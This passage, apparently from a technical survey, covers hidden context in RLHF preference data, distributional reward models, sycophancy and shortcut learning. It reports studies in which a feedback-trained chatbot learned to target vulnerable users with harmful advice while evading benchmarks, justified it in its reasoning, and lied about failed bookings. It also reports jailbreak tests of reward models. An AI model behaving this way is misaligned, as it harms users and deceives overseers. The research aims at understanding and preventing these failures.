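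Collecting more than one comparison from each labeller would recover some of the missing information. With only one comparison per person, a population in which nobody cares produces the same 50/50 labels as one split evenly between strong opposing views. According to results that Halpern and colleagues survey, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of labeller and how common each is, under some assumptions about the structure of their preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise comparisons can't reveal the types and that rankings of three or more replies are necessary. The two claims are compatible if the second is about comparisons that aren't linked to individual labellers, since a ranking of three replies amounts to several comparisons known to come from the same person.

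### Helpfulness and harmlessness labels in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for these effects in HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is whether the labeller was asked about helpfulness or harmlessness. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both. They then tested each model on jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to trick a model into a harmful reply. One prompt asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Each prompt came with a safe reply and a harmful one, and they counted how often the reward model scored the harmful reply higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with the labellers about which of two replies to an ordinary request was more helpful.

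| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the unsafe reply | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

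The harmlessness model is nearly always right about jailbreaks but no better than chance on helpfulness. The combined model judges helpfulness fairly well but still scores the unsafe reply higher a quarter of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the Borda count, because a harmful reply that is very helpful can collect enough helpfulness votes to outrank the safe one.

Another possible explanation is that the combined model applied the helpfulness standard in full, without averaging, to prompts it misclassified as harmless. A reward model can often identify the task from a request's wording, and a request for a Wikipedia article looks like an ordinary writing task. The results are consistent with both explanations, and both could have contributed.

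The lower rows of the table come from distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose for detecting hidden context. It gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. In the mean-and-variance version the range is a normal distribution, and the predicted chance that reply A beats reply B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

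where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each reply's score and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. In both, a wide range is supposed to indicate disagreement and not a shortage of data, so more labels won't necessarily make it narrower.

The width of the ranges leads to a measure of how much hidden context a dataset contains:

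$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(y)]}$$

In the mean-and-variance version, the visible input explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The share dropped to 0.53 even though the model had no information that there were two kinds of label. In the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 came from mixed objectives in one version and from harmlessness alone in the other, no fixed value can show that objectives are mixed. A trainer has to fit the same kind of model to different parts of the data and compare the results, which requires a guess about how to divide the data.

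Knowing the range also makes it possible to score replies cautiously. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each reply at the 1st percentile of its distribution. On the stop-sign prompt, the harmful reply had the higher mean but also the wider range, so its 1st percentile was lower than the safe reply's. Scoring this way reduced unsafe choices to 13.4% in the categorical version, though helpfulness was two percentage points lower than with the standard combined model. All of the improvement came from the cautious scoring, because both distributional models did worse than the standard one when scored by their means.

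These tests measure how reward models rank prepared replies. Nobody trained a policy on the cautious scores, and a policy trained that way might learn to give a bland reply to everything as the safest way to get a narrow range.

### Context that the model can guess

Hidden context often leaves traces in the input, as the two parts of HH-RLHF do in the wording of their requests. Write $z$ for the hidden context and $x$ for the input. The best prediction that a reward model can make is then a weighted average:

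$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(A \succ B \mid x, z)$$

The weights $P(z \mid x)$ depend on what the input reveals about the context. Suppose labellers prefer a refusal 90% of the time under harmlessness instructions and 10% of the time under helpfulness instructions. If a request's wording makes it 95% likely to come from the harmlessness data, the predicted chance that labellers prefer the refusal is 86%. If that likelihood is only 10%, the predicted chance falls to 18%. Anything that helps the model guess the context, including a dataset's format, will therefore affect how it scores refusals.

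Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a case where the hidden context is the kind of person giving the rating. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, as a chatbot therapist for simulated users who struggled with gambling, drinking, theft and similar problems. A copy of the same model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as approved and the lowest-rated sixteenth as disapproved, and trained the chatbot on both.

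Most of the simulated users gave high ratings to sound advice, but a minority gave them when the chatbot encouraged the behaviour they were tempted by. The chatbot's input included a short profile of each user but not how that user would rate it. Profiles in the minority hinted at a gullible person who depended on the chatbot, while the others described someone independent. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

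When a cue distinguishes the two groups of users, their ratings apply to different inputs, so the minority only has to be large enough to provide examples for the model to learn from. Without a cue, the ratings from 2% of users could hardly have outweighed those from the other 98%.

A model might treat a person described as gullible differently for reasons that have little to do with ratings, so the researchers also tried other cues, this time dividing the users equally between the two groups. In one version the profiles differed only in favourite colour, with red for the users who rewarded harmful replies and blue for the rest. Colour had no bearing on what anyone needed from a therapist and was useful to the model only because it predicted the ratings. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and it did so faster than with the gullible profiles. Williams and colleagues suspect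 that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful.

In another version, there were no profiles and the two groups' opening messages were hard to tell apart. The chatbot had difficulty distinguishing the groups from one message but not from two. When both groups started with identical messages, it had to infer the type of user from the rest of the conversation. In that case, it produced harmful conversations with 75% of the users who rewarded them and 20% of those who didn't. The researchers expect these figures to change with the mix of users, because a model that is unsure which type it is talking to does best by assuming the more common one, after allowing for how much each choice could gain or lose.

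Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. Scores often barely moved, even when every user in training rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of users did, the trained model was indistinguishable from the original on these benchmarks, whose prompts don't contain the profiles that trigger the behaviour. Reading the model's reasoning didn't help much with detection either. When the researchers asked the model to think in writing before it replied, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

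They tried two ways of preventing the problem. Mixing in safety comparisons from HH-RLHF, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but did improve the benchmark scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in a ticket-booking task where the booking tool always failed, chatbots trained without the filter lied that the booking had gone through. Those trained with it stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter failed to catch.

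The main weakness of the study is its simulated users. A single model playing a whole population probably rates more consistently than real people would, which makes the pattern easier to learn. Paid labellers are also harder to target than users, because the policy usually has no information about who will judge its reply. Williams and colleagues note an exception when labellers hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did for HH-RLHF.

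### Agreeing with the user

The most familiar cue about the person giving feedback is their stated opinion. Suppose people ask a chatbot about school funding and rate its answers. An answer that favours more spending gets good ratings from supporters and bad ones from opponents. If the questions were neutral, the model could do no better than give the answer with the best average rating. But someone who asks "Don't you think schools waste enough already?" reveals which answer they will rate well, so a model can get good ratings from both groups by agreeing with each questioner. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy, and it includes agreeing with a false claim because the user believes it.

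Williams and colleagues included a setting of this kind, with questions from liberal, conservative, socialist and far-right users. The model was already fairly agreeable before training, and by the end it endorsed even the most extreme views. They note that earlier research had found sycophancy in language models and some evidence that human feedback contributes to it. In 2024 it was still unclear how much of the sycophancy came from feedback and how much from the models' initial training text.

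Commercial models have had the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI said that several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy.

Common tests for sycophancy use factual questions. One benchmark asks the model a quiz question twice, the second time adding a sentence such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, and measures how much accuracy falls. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, training on user feedback often had no effect on this measure. A model that keeps its answer about a capital city may still agree with any political opinion a user states, so a trainer needs to test with both facts and opinions.

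Models should adapt to the user in some ways. A beginner and an expert should get different explanations of the same illness, but the same diagnosis. Ratings don't distinguish good adaptation from bad, since a beginner who rewards simple words and a user who rewards a false claim they believe both teach the model to adapt to the person asking. Trainers have to decide which parts of a reply may vary with the user and check that the others stay the same.

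### What each remedy needs

The most direct remedy is to put the context into the reward model's input. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* breaks down the error that remains. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two replies in the actual context $c$, and let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the model's estimate of it. If the system guesses that the context is $\hat c$, then

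$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term is the error in judging the replies when the context is known, and the second is the error from guessing the wrong context. The remedy therefore needs both a reward model that uses stated context correctly and a way to find out the context of each new request.

Reward models don't automatically meet the first requirement. The researchers found that existing ones improved when given context but sometimes failed to take it fully into account. To train a better one, they used their preference-reversal datasets, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 examples. In one, a user requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and the better essay uses nutritional facts or considers the economics of the food industry, depending on who the user is. A model with 7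 billion parameters trained on these examples judged replies in context better than a model ten times its size and GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers admit that they made the examples rather easy to judge once the context is known, so messier contexts may be harder.

A useful profile of a user could be inferred from 16 to 32 of that person's choices. Such a profile may supply the missing context when the opposite labels come from differences in taste. It is less promising for refusals, where the relevant context is often the user's intent, and a person with bad intentions can claim to be a doctor or a security researcher.

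Adding context can also backfire when the feedback is bad in some contexts. The chatbot therapist could single out gullible users because its input included the user's profile throughout training. Before adding a column to the data, trainers should look at the feedback for each of the column's values and decide whether they want the model to follow it.

Distributional preference learning has the advantage of needing no record of the context. A trainer changes the form of the reward model's output and chooses how cautious to be. The trainer must also keep the individual labels, because majority verdicts erase the disagreement the model needs to learn from. The method doesn't identify which side of a disagreement is right. Cautious scoring lowers the score of anything labellers disagree about, including correct statements that some of them dislike.

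A distributional reward model gives a wide range of scores only when it can't guess the context, so it can miss opposite feedback when it can. In the favourite-colour experiment, users who liked red consistently rewarded harmful replies. A model that could see users' profiles could learn to give those replies a high score with a narrow range for these users, and no warning would appear. Low $r^2$ is useful evidence of hidden context, but high $r^2$ doesn't rule out opposite feedback that the model has learned to sort by some cue.

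A third option is to train several reward models or policies, each suited to a different group, without knowing who belongs to which group. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, start from a large random set of candidates. They shuffle the labelled comparisons and go through them in order, discarding the candidates that disagree with each label unless that would discard all of them. The remaining candidate goes into the next generation, and they repeat the selection with a new shuffle. When two labels conflict, the one that comes first in the shuffle takes priority, so different shuffles favour candidates that serve different groups. They then make small random changes to the selected candidates and start again.

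On the same jailbreak test, a set of reward models made this way scored the unsafe reply higher 17.6% of the time when the researchers averaged the models' scores, and 15.0% when they used the 10th percentile. Agreement on helpfulness was about 66% in both cases. Even without cautious scoring, the averaged result is better than the standard model's 25.1%. The best result with cautious scoring is still the categorical model's 13.4%. The procedure changes only the last layer of an existing reward model and took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

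Separate reward models also retain information about whether the same users like different replies, which a range of scores for each reply loses. Imagine a conversation with two replies, each of which pleases half of the users. If both replies please the same half, the other half gets nothing from the conversation, but if they please different halves, everyone gets something. The range of scores for each reply is the same in both cases, but a complete reward model for each group can distinguish them. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say that this distinction doesn't matter when a model gives a single reply but becomes important over a series of actions.

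To serve a particular person or group, the developer has to pick a member of the set using a few labels from them. In a simple simulation, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues did this with 2% as many comparisons as the training set contained. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that needs less data, in which a person's reward model is a weighted sum of a few shared ones. Only the weights are specific to the person, so very few comparisons are enough to fit them. The method assumes that the person's tastes are a blend of those already in the training data, so it may be a poor fit for someone with an unusual but reasonable standard.

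Label noise is a bigger problem for training a set. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy can rank more comparisons correctly without getting wrong some that this one gets right. The proof doesn't guarantee that the selection will find that policy, because the selection only compares the candidates it is given. The proof also assumes that the labels contain no errors. Real labellers contradict themselves, and a method designed to preserve conflicting preferences may also preserve a reward model that fits somebody's mistakes.

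Halpern and colleagues list several ways to use such a set of policies. A system can show several replies side by side, pick the policy that suits the user's stated preference, or choose one at random so that each view gets its share over many conversations. They also warn that fitting a model to each user can narrow the information people receive and reinforce what they already believe, which is another form of sycophancy. Random choice would sometimes give users the policy that answers dangerous requests, which is also the flaw in matching the 70/30 vote. Before release, a developer would have to remove any policy that serves a group whose feedback rewards harm, which requires someone to check what each policy does.

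## Predicting which visible feature the model will use

In the invented refusal dataset, harmful intent and the attack team's format fit the labels equally well, so training error doesn't determine which one the model uses. That depends on how training changes the weights and on what the model could already detect. A developer can roughly estimate both before training.

### Two features that fit equally well

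Logistic regression with two inputs is enough to show the mechanism. Let $h$ be $+1$ for a harmful request and $-1$ for a harmless one, and let $f$ be $+1$ for the attack team's format and $-1$ for any other. Suppose the format is the stronger signal, so that the model receives intent at scale 1 and format at scale 3. Its score for refusing is

$$g = w_h \cdot h + w_f \cdot 3f$$

and it predicts that the labeller prefers the refusal with probability $\sigma(g)$. In the Bradley-Terry formula, $g$ is the gap between the refusal's score and the answer's.

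In the training data, $h$ and $f$ are always equal. A harmful request therefore scores $m = w_h + 3w_f$, a harmless one scores $-m$, and the training error depends only on $m$. Setting $w_h = 5$ and $w_f = 0$ gives $m = 5$, and so does setting $w_h = 0$ and $w_f = 1.67$, so the training error is the same. But a model with the first weights refuses harmful requests in any format, while a model with the second refuses anything in the attack team's format.

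Training starts with both weights at zero and moves each one in proportion to its input. With step size $\eta$,

$$\Delta w_h = \eta\,\sigma(-m)\cdot 1, \qquad \Delta w_f = \eta\,\sigma(-m)\cdot 3$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. It is the same in both equations, so the format weight is three times the intent weight at every step. The format weight also multiplies an input three times as large, so format contributes nine times as much to the score as intent does, or 90% of the total. In general, a feature's weight grows in proportion to its scale, so its contribution to the score grows with the square of its scale.

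When $m$ reaches 5, the intent contributes 0.5 and the format 4.5, and the model has a 99.3% chance of refusing the harmful requests it trained on. A harmful request in an ordinary format scores $0.5 - 4.5 = -4$, so the model has only a 1.8% chance of refusing it. The format outweighs the intent at every stage of training, so stopping training earlier or later doesn't change the decision.

Counterexamples reduce the model's reliance on the format, but slowly. Suppose that in 1% of the training examples the format predicts the wrong label and the intent predicts the right one. If both features had scale 1, the model would favor the right label on these examples from the first step. With the format at scale 3, the model reaches 95% confidence on the other 99% of the data early on, but takes about 60 times as long to start getting the counterexamples right. A short training run could easily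 end between those two points.

### What scale stands for in a language model

For a language model, whose features have no preset scale, the closest equivalent is how much the model's internal activations change when a feature changes, because training adjusts weights that act on those activations. A format that alters every line of a request may change the activations more than a difference in intent that depends on one clause near the end.

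*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature's availability as how easily a model can extract it, in contrast to its predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label. The paper varies availability through amplification, which makes the feature larger or repeats it, and nesting, which puts it behind nonlinear steps that the model has to undo.

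The two-input model no longer predicts well which feature a model will use once the features are noisy. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were nearly unbiased when each feature was right only part of the time, probably because the examples on which the features disagreed corrected the weights. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units brought back a bias towards the more available feature. In their theory of a very wide network of this kind, reliance on a feature depends on the product of its scale and a quantity that rises with its predictivity, so a large enough scale makes up for low predictivity, and vice versa.

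Real networks also change their features as they train. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this effect in a very simple network in which each effective weight is the product of two others. If training leaves the features as they are, it finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, as in the logistic example. If training reshapes the features, it finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. In the example with $m = 5$, this second rule sets the format weight to 1.67 and the intent weight to zero, so the format supplies all of the score instead of 90%.

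Pretraining can have the opposite effect. In the same theory, a feature that the network used during pretraining carries a smaller penalty when it is used again. When the features stay fixed, each one's contribution is proportional to its squared scale divided by this penalty. Intent would then match the format if its penalty were a ninth as large. So a model that already relies heavily on a concept like harm may favour it over a cue with a larger scale, but the size of this effect has to be measured.

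### Predictivity against availability

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested image networks on pictures that varied in shape, texture and colour. Before training, a linear classifier reading a network's upper layers recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on labels that two of these properties each predicted perfectly. The trained networks represented colour more strongly than shape and shape more strongly than texture, the same order as before training. Sometimes training made the weaker property harder to recover, even though it predicted every label.

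In another experiment, the harder feature was more reliable than the easy one. Each input was a string of 32 bits. A single linear layer could read the easy feature from one half, but the hard feature in the other half required a nonlinear comparison of bits. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, yet the network already relied more on the easy feature when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

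Researchers call this preference for the simpler of several usable rules simplicity bias. "Simple" means easy for that particular network to compute, which may differ from what a person finds simple. When a model relies on a simple feature that does not cause the correct decision, imitation learning researchers call this causal confusion.

Hermann and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of scales, with 3,200 training examples and an intended feature that was right 90% of the time. Networks still relied mostly on a shortcut that was right less often once its scale was large enough, and deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut than shallow ones. The same happened with photographs of birds, where the species group predicted the label 99% of the time and the background less often. The network relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would, and shrinking the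 background or removing its colour reduced this reliance.

### How pretraining shifts the choice

None of these networks started with anything like a language model's knowledge. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked whether what a language model represents after pretraining predicts which feature it will use. They built 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one, the grammatical sentences had verbs that agreed with their subjects, but they also began with certain words such as "often", which a model could use as a shortcut. The researchers then added counterexamples, ungrammatical sentences with the shortcut, in proportions from 0% to 50%.

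The researchers measured each feature's extractability, meaning how quickly a classifier built on the pretrained model learns to detect it. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples a model needed before it used the intended feature. Across the four pretrained language models tested, the rank correlation between relative extractability and the number of counterexamples needed ranged from −0.50 for GPT-2 to −0.82 for BERT. When the intended feature was the easier one, the models used it even without counterexamples. Relative extractability generally predicted behaviour better than the extractability of either feature alone, so a developer who finds that a model detects harm very well may wrongly conclude that it will use harm. The evidence is correlational, since nobody changed a feature's extractability to see whether the model's choice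 changed.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, with rewards that reverse according to the prompt. GPT-2 continued film reviews and earned a high reward for positive text if the prompt had the intended feature, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and for negative text if it didn't. A shortcut, such as the word "review" in front of the rating, accompanied the intended feature. Again, harder intended features needed more counterexamples. In the hardest task, many counterexamples made the policy fail in a different way, by writing negative text for every prompt, which earns a high reward most of the time when the intended feature is rare. The researchers left out runs that failed to learn even the basic task, so these results describe only runs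 that learned at least that much.

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that RoBERTa language models needed much more pretraining to prefer grammatical features over surface ones than to detect them. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then trained each model on sentences whose labels fitted both a grammatical feature, such as a main verb ending in "-ing", and a surface feature, such as containing the word "the". Separate tests showed that most of the models could detect both features. But without training examples that ruled out the surface feature, only the 30-billion-word model often used the grammatical one, and even that model frequently used the surface one.

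The share of counterexamples needed varies enormously between these experiments:

| Model | Condition | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (Warstadt and colleagues) | 1 million words of pretraining | More than 1% |
| RoBERTa | 10 or 100 million words | 0.3% to 1% |
| RoBERTa | 1 billion words | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| RoBERTa | About 30 billion words | 0% to 0.1% |
| GPT-2 (Cruz and colleagues) | Task using the words "film" and "movie" | 1% |
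| GPT-2 | Task using a numerical rating | 5% |
| GPT-2 | Task using a count of blank spaces | 50% |

The RoBERTa figures are the points at which the grammatical rule starts to overtake the surface rule, averaged over many tasks. That is a less demanding test than the one behind the GPT-2 figures, which require a high reward on prompts with only the shortcut. In the invented dataset, the violent word has 32 counterexamples in 1,000, or 3.2%, and the format has none. The RoBERTa figures still suggest that 3.2% could well be enough to keep a thoroughly pretrained model from relying on the word.

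RoBERTa's preference also depended on the kind of surface feature. It seldom relied on sentence length but strongly preferred capitalisation, where every word in a sentence started with a capital letter. Capitalisation applies to the whole sentence, much as a shared format applies to a whole request.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), Si, Friedman and colleagues tested larger models without training them. They put 16 labelled examples in GPT-3's prompt, with labels that fitted two features equally well, then asked it to label texts where the features disagreed. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the original GPT-3 mostly used other features instead. When the sentence pairs differed in genre (government documents or fiction), it labelled 87.9% of the test items by genre, compared with 28.7% for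 a version trained to follow instructions. On toxic comments, the task closest to judging harm, neither version had a clear preference between toxicity and alternatives such as length or the religion mentioned.

Stating the intended feature in words raised the instruction-trained model's use of the standard feature by 12.2 percentage points on average, and replacing half of the examples with counterexamples raised it by 9.4 points. For the original model, the instruction raised it by only 1.6 points and the counterexamples by 12.9. However, a preference that a model shows when prompted may not carry over to training. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information in prompts and in training, and found that they often generalised more flexibly from prompts.

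### A comparison of post-training methods

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, May 2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. KTO learns from single replies marked good or bad. The nine datasets covered school maths, questions about a passage, and instructions with constraints. In each, either 10% or 90% of the examples had an artificial pattern. Sometimes the correct replies contained an irrelevant word or date, and sometimes the data covered only a narrow range of answers.

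These are the average accuracies, in per cent, on tests without the restriction. Each cell gives the result with 10% of patterned data and then with 90%:

| Dataset and pattern | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, irrelevant word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 80.2 → 80.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 |
| Maths, answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 80.0 → 75.1 | 78.7 → 77.9 |
| Passage, irrelevant word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 31.1 → 30.6 | 30.5 → 30.7 |
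| Passage, irrelevant date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 30.4 → 31.7 | 31.1 → 30.2 |
| Passage, answer always late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.2 → 29.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 |
| Passage, correct reply always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.7 → 20.0 | 30.9 → 28.4 |
| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 38.4 → 39.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 |

On the other two instruction datasets, most models scored close to zero under every condition.

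Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are more robust in maths and SFT is better for questions about a passage. The table supports this for overall accuracy, but it is doubtful as a claim about shortcuts, because the gaps between methods were already there when 10% of the data had the pattern. The change in accuracy from 10% to 90% is the better measure, and on maths SFT improved. SFT's two large losses came from the late answers and from "no answer", where DPO's accuracy hardly changed. This may only be because DPO changed the models less, since the SFT runs used a learning rate almost seven times as high.

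The study also provides little evidence about how models choose between features of the context. In most datasets the pattern is in the reply, so a model could learn to add a pointless date to every answer and still score well. Only the late answers clearly test a misleading property of the input, and SFT lost 12 points on them.

### Whether better models choose better features

The experiments with RoBERTa and GPT-3 give some reason to hope that better pretrained models will favour the concept the trainers intended. With more pretraining, RoBERTa preferred abstract features more readily, and instruction training made GPT-3 rely less on genre and more on meaning. If this trend holds, current models should be less likely than earlier ones to refuse a request because of one violent word.

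But a better model is also better at finding subtle regularities, including accidental ones. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that language models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, use word frequency as a clue to whether one sentence follows from another. Training on the task made them rely on it more. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) reports that overlap in wording still misleads such models, as researchers had documented in much smaller ones. And the chatbot therapist described earlier learned to pick out users by their favourite colour.

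Both expectations are probably right, for different shortcuts. Pretraining helps a model use the intended feature instead of cues that carry little meaning in ordinary text, such as punctuation. It gives no such advantage over cues that are informative about text. Recognising the kind of document helps a model predict the next word, so a well-pretrained model should be very good at telling an attack team's prompts from ordinary users' requests. It may not find harm any easier to detect than this difference. As in the experiments of Lovering and colleagues, the feature the model uses depends on how easy each is to detect relative to the other, and improving a model can make both easier to detect.

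*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports checking the model before training. The paper studies models that behave badly across many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The activations that the test prompts produced before this training predicted how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. Changing the learning schedule may do little to alter the outcome, since the researchers tried different schedules and found no convincing run that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

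### Ranking candidate features before training

No published formula gives the probability that a model will use a particular shortcut. A developer can still put the candidates in a sensible order with a few days' work:

1. List the intended feature and everything else that differs between requests where labellers preferred a refusal and those where they preferred an answer. Include the source, format, length, topic, language, system instructions and user profile, along with individual words.

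2. For each candidate, count the examples that have it without the intended feature, and those that have the intended feature without it. If both counts are zero, the data are underspecified.

3. Measure how easily the model can extract each feature, using the exact version that is about to go into training. One method trains a small classifier on a first block of examples, adds up its errors on the next block in bits, retrains it on both blocks and continues. A low total means the feature is easy to learn. Divide the shortcut's total by the intended feature's, so that a ratio below 1 marks the shortcut as easier.

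4. Do this measurement on separate data in which the shortcut and the intended feature vary independently. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to the correct label, so figures from the training set mix the two properties.

5. Put shortcuts with no counterexamples and a ratio below 1 at the top. Next come the other shortcuts with no counterexamples, since nothing in the data counts against them either. Below these, rank by how few counterexamples there are and how low the ratio is. A share of 1% may be plenty for a feature that the model extracts easily and far too little for a difficult one.

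6. Give the model about 16 ambiguous examples in a prompt and see how it labels requests on which the features disagree. This takes minutes, but it is weaker evidence than a small training run on the same examples with several random seeds.

7. Remove or balance the top candidate and measure again. In the bird photographs, the availability measure detected a shortcut that the network learned before the intended feature and missed another that it learned later.

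## Learning the wrong cause: evidence from imitation and reward learning

Some features predict an action well because they result from it. The best-known example comes from imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce an expert's actions, much as SFT trains one to reproduce example replies. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One receives the view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings, but only the network with the covered dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

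A driver who brakes for a pedestrian holds the pedal down for many frames, and the dashboard's brake light is on in nearly all of them. A network trained to imitate the driver can therefore use the light to predict the driver's next action almost perfectly. The light is also easier to detect than a pedestrian, because it always appears in the same place. It gives the wrong prediction only in the few frames in which the driver starts to brake. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network itself brakes. But the network has learned to brake only when the light is already on, so it doesn't start braking.

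### More information, worse driving

To test this mechanism, de Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same expert demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action as an extra input. They did this for two control tasks (driving a weak car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop) and three Atari games, where a small number in the corner of the screen showed the previous action. Both kinds of network predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But when they had to act for themselves, the networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the error on held-out data and the score in the game.

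The researchers found the same pattern in driving results from Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, who trained networks in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Some networks received the car's own past positions and others didn't:

| Input | Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
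| Without history | 0.989 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The margins of error are wide, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. But de Haan and colleagues cite two other driving studies in which giving the model history also made imitation worse.

A trainer can't find the error by testing on held-out recordings of the same expert, just as held-out comparisons couldn't expose the format rule in the invented refusal dataset. Choosing the model with the lower held-out error can also mean choosing the one that performs worse, as it would have in both Pong and the driving test. A better warning sign is an input that improves held-out predictions but makes the model worse in use. A trainer can look for this by training one model with the suspect input and one without it, then trying out both.

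More statistical analysis of the recordings doesn't help much to identify the true causes. In the hill task, the car's position and speed caused the expert's actions, and the previous action did not. Position carried 0.377 bits of information about the next action, speed 0.707 bits and the previous action 0.654 bits. After the researchers took the preceding moment into account, all three fell below 0.03 bits. The laws of motion determine the present position and speed from the past ones, so even the true causes seem to add almost no information.

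### The copycat problem

A network can learn to copy the previous action even when its input doesn't show that action directly. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. If the recording has 60 frames of braking followed by 40 of accelerating, a network that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes. On the road, the network repeats its own braking and never sets off. Any model with even a short memory can learn this rule, because two successive images are enough to infer the driver's previous action.

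Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator's input reveals the earlier ones. To detect it, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, on the expert's behaviour and then on the imitator's. The imitator's actions were easier to predict in all six simulated robot tasks. The prediction error was an eighth as large for the imitator as for the expert in the hopping task, and less than a thirtieth as large in a task with a humanoid robot. Imitators with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward, and some simulated runners never started to move.

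The obvious remedy is to hide the misleading cue. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes an earlier method that drops the car's past positions from half of the training examples. But past observations also contain useful information, such as how fast other cars are moving. Wen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the previous action from the imitator's internal representation, and trained the imitator to make that prediction fail. The second network also received the correct next action, so training did not push the imitator to discard information it needed for its own prediction. This improved performance without further expert queries or interaction with the environment, but the trainer has to know in advance which cue to remove.

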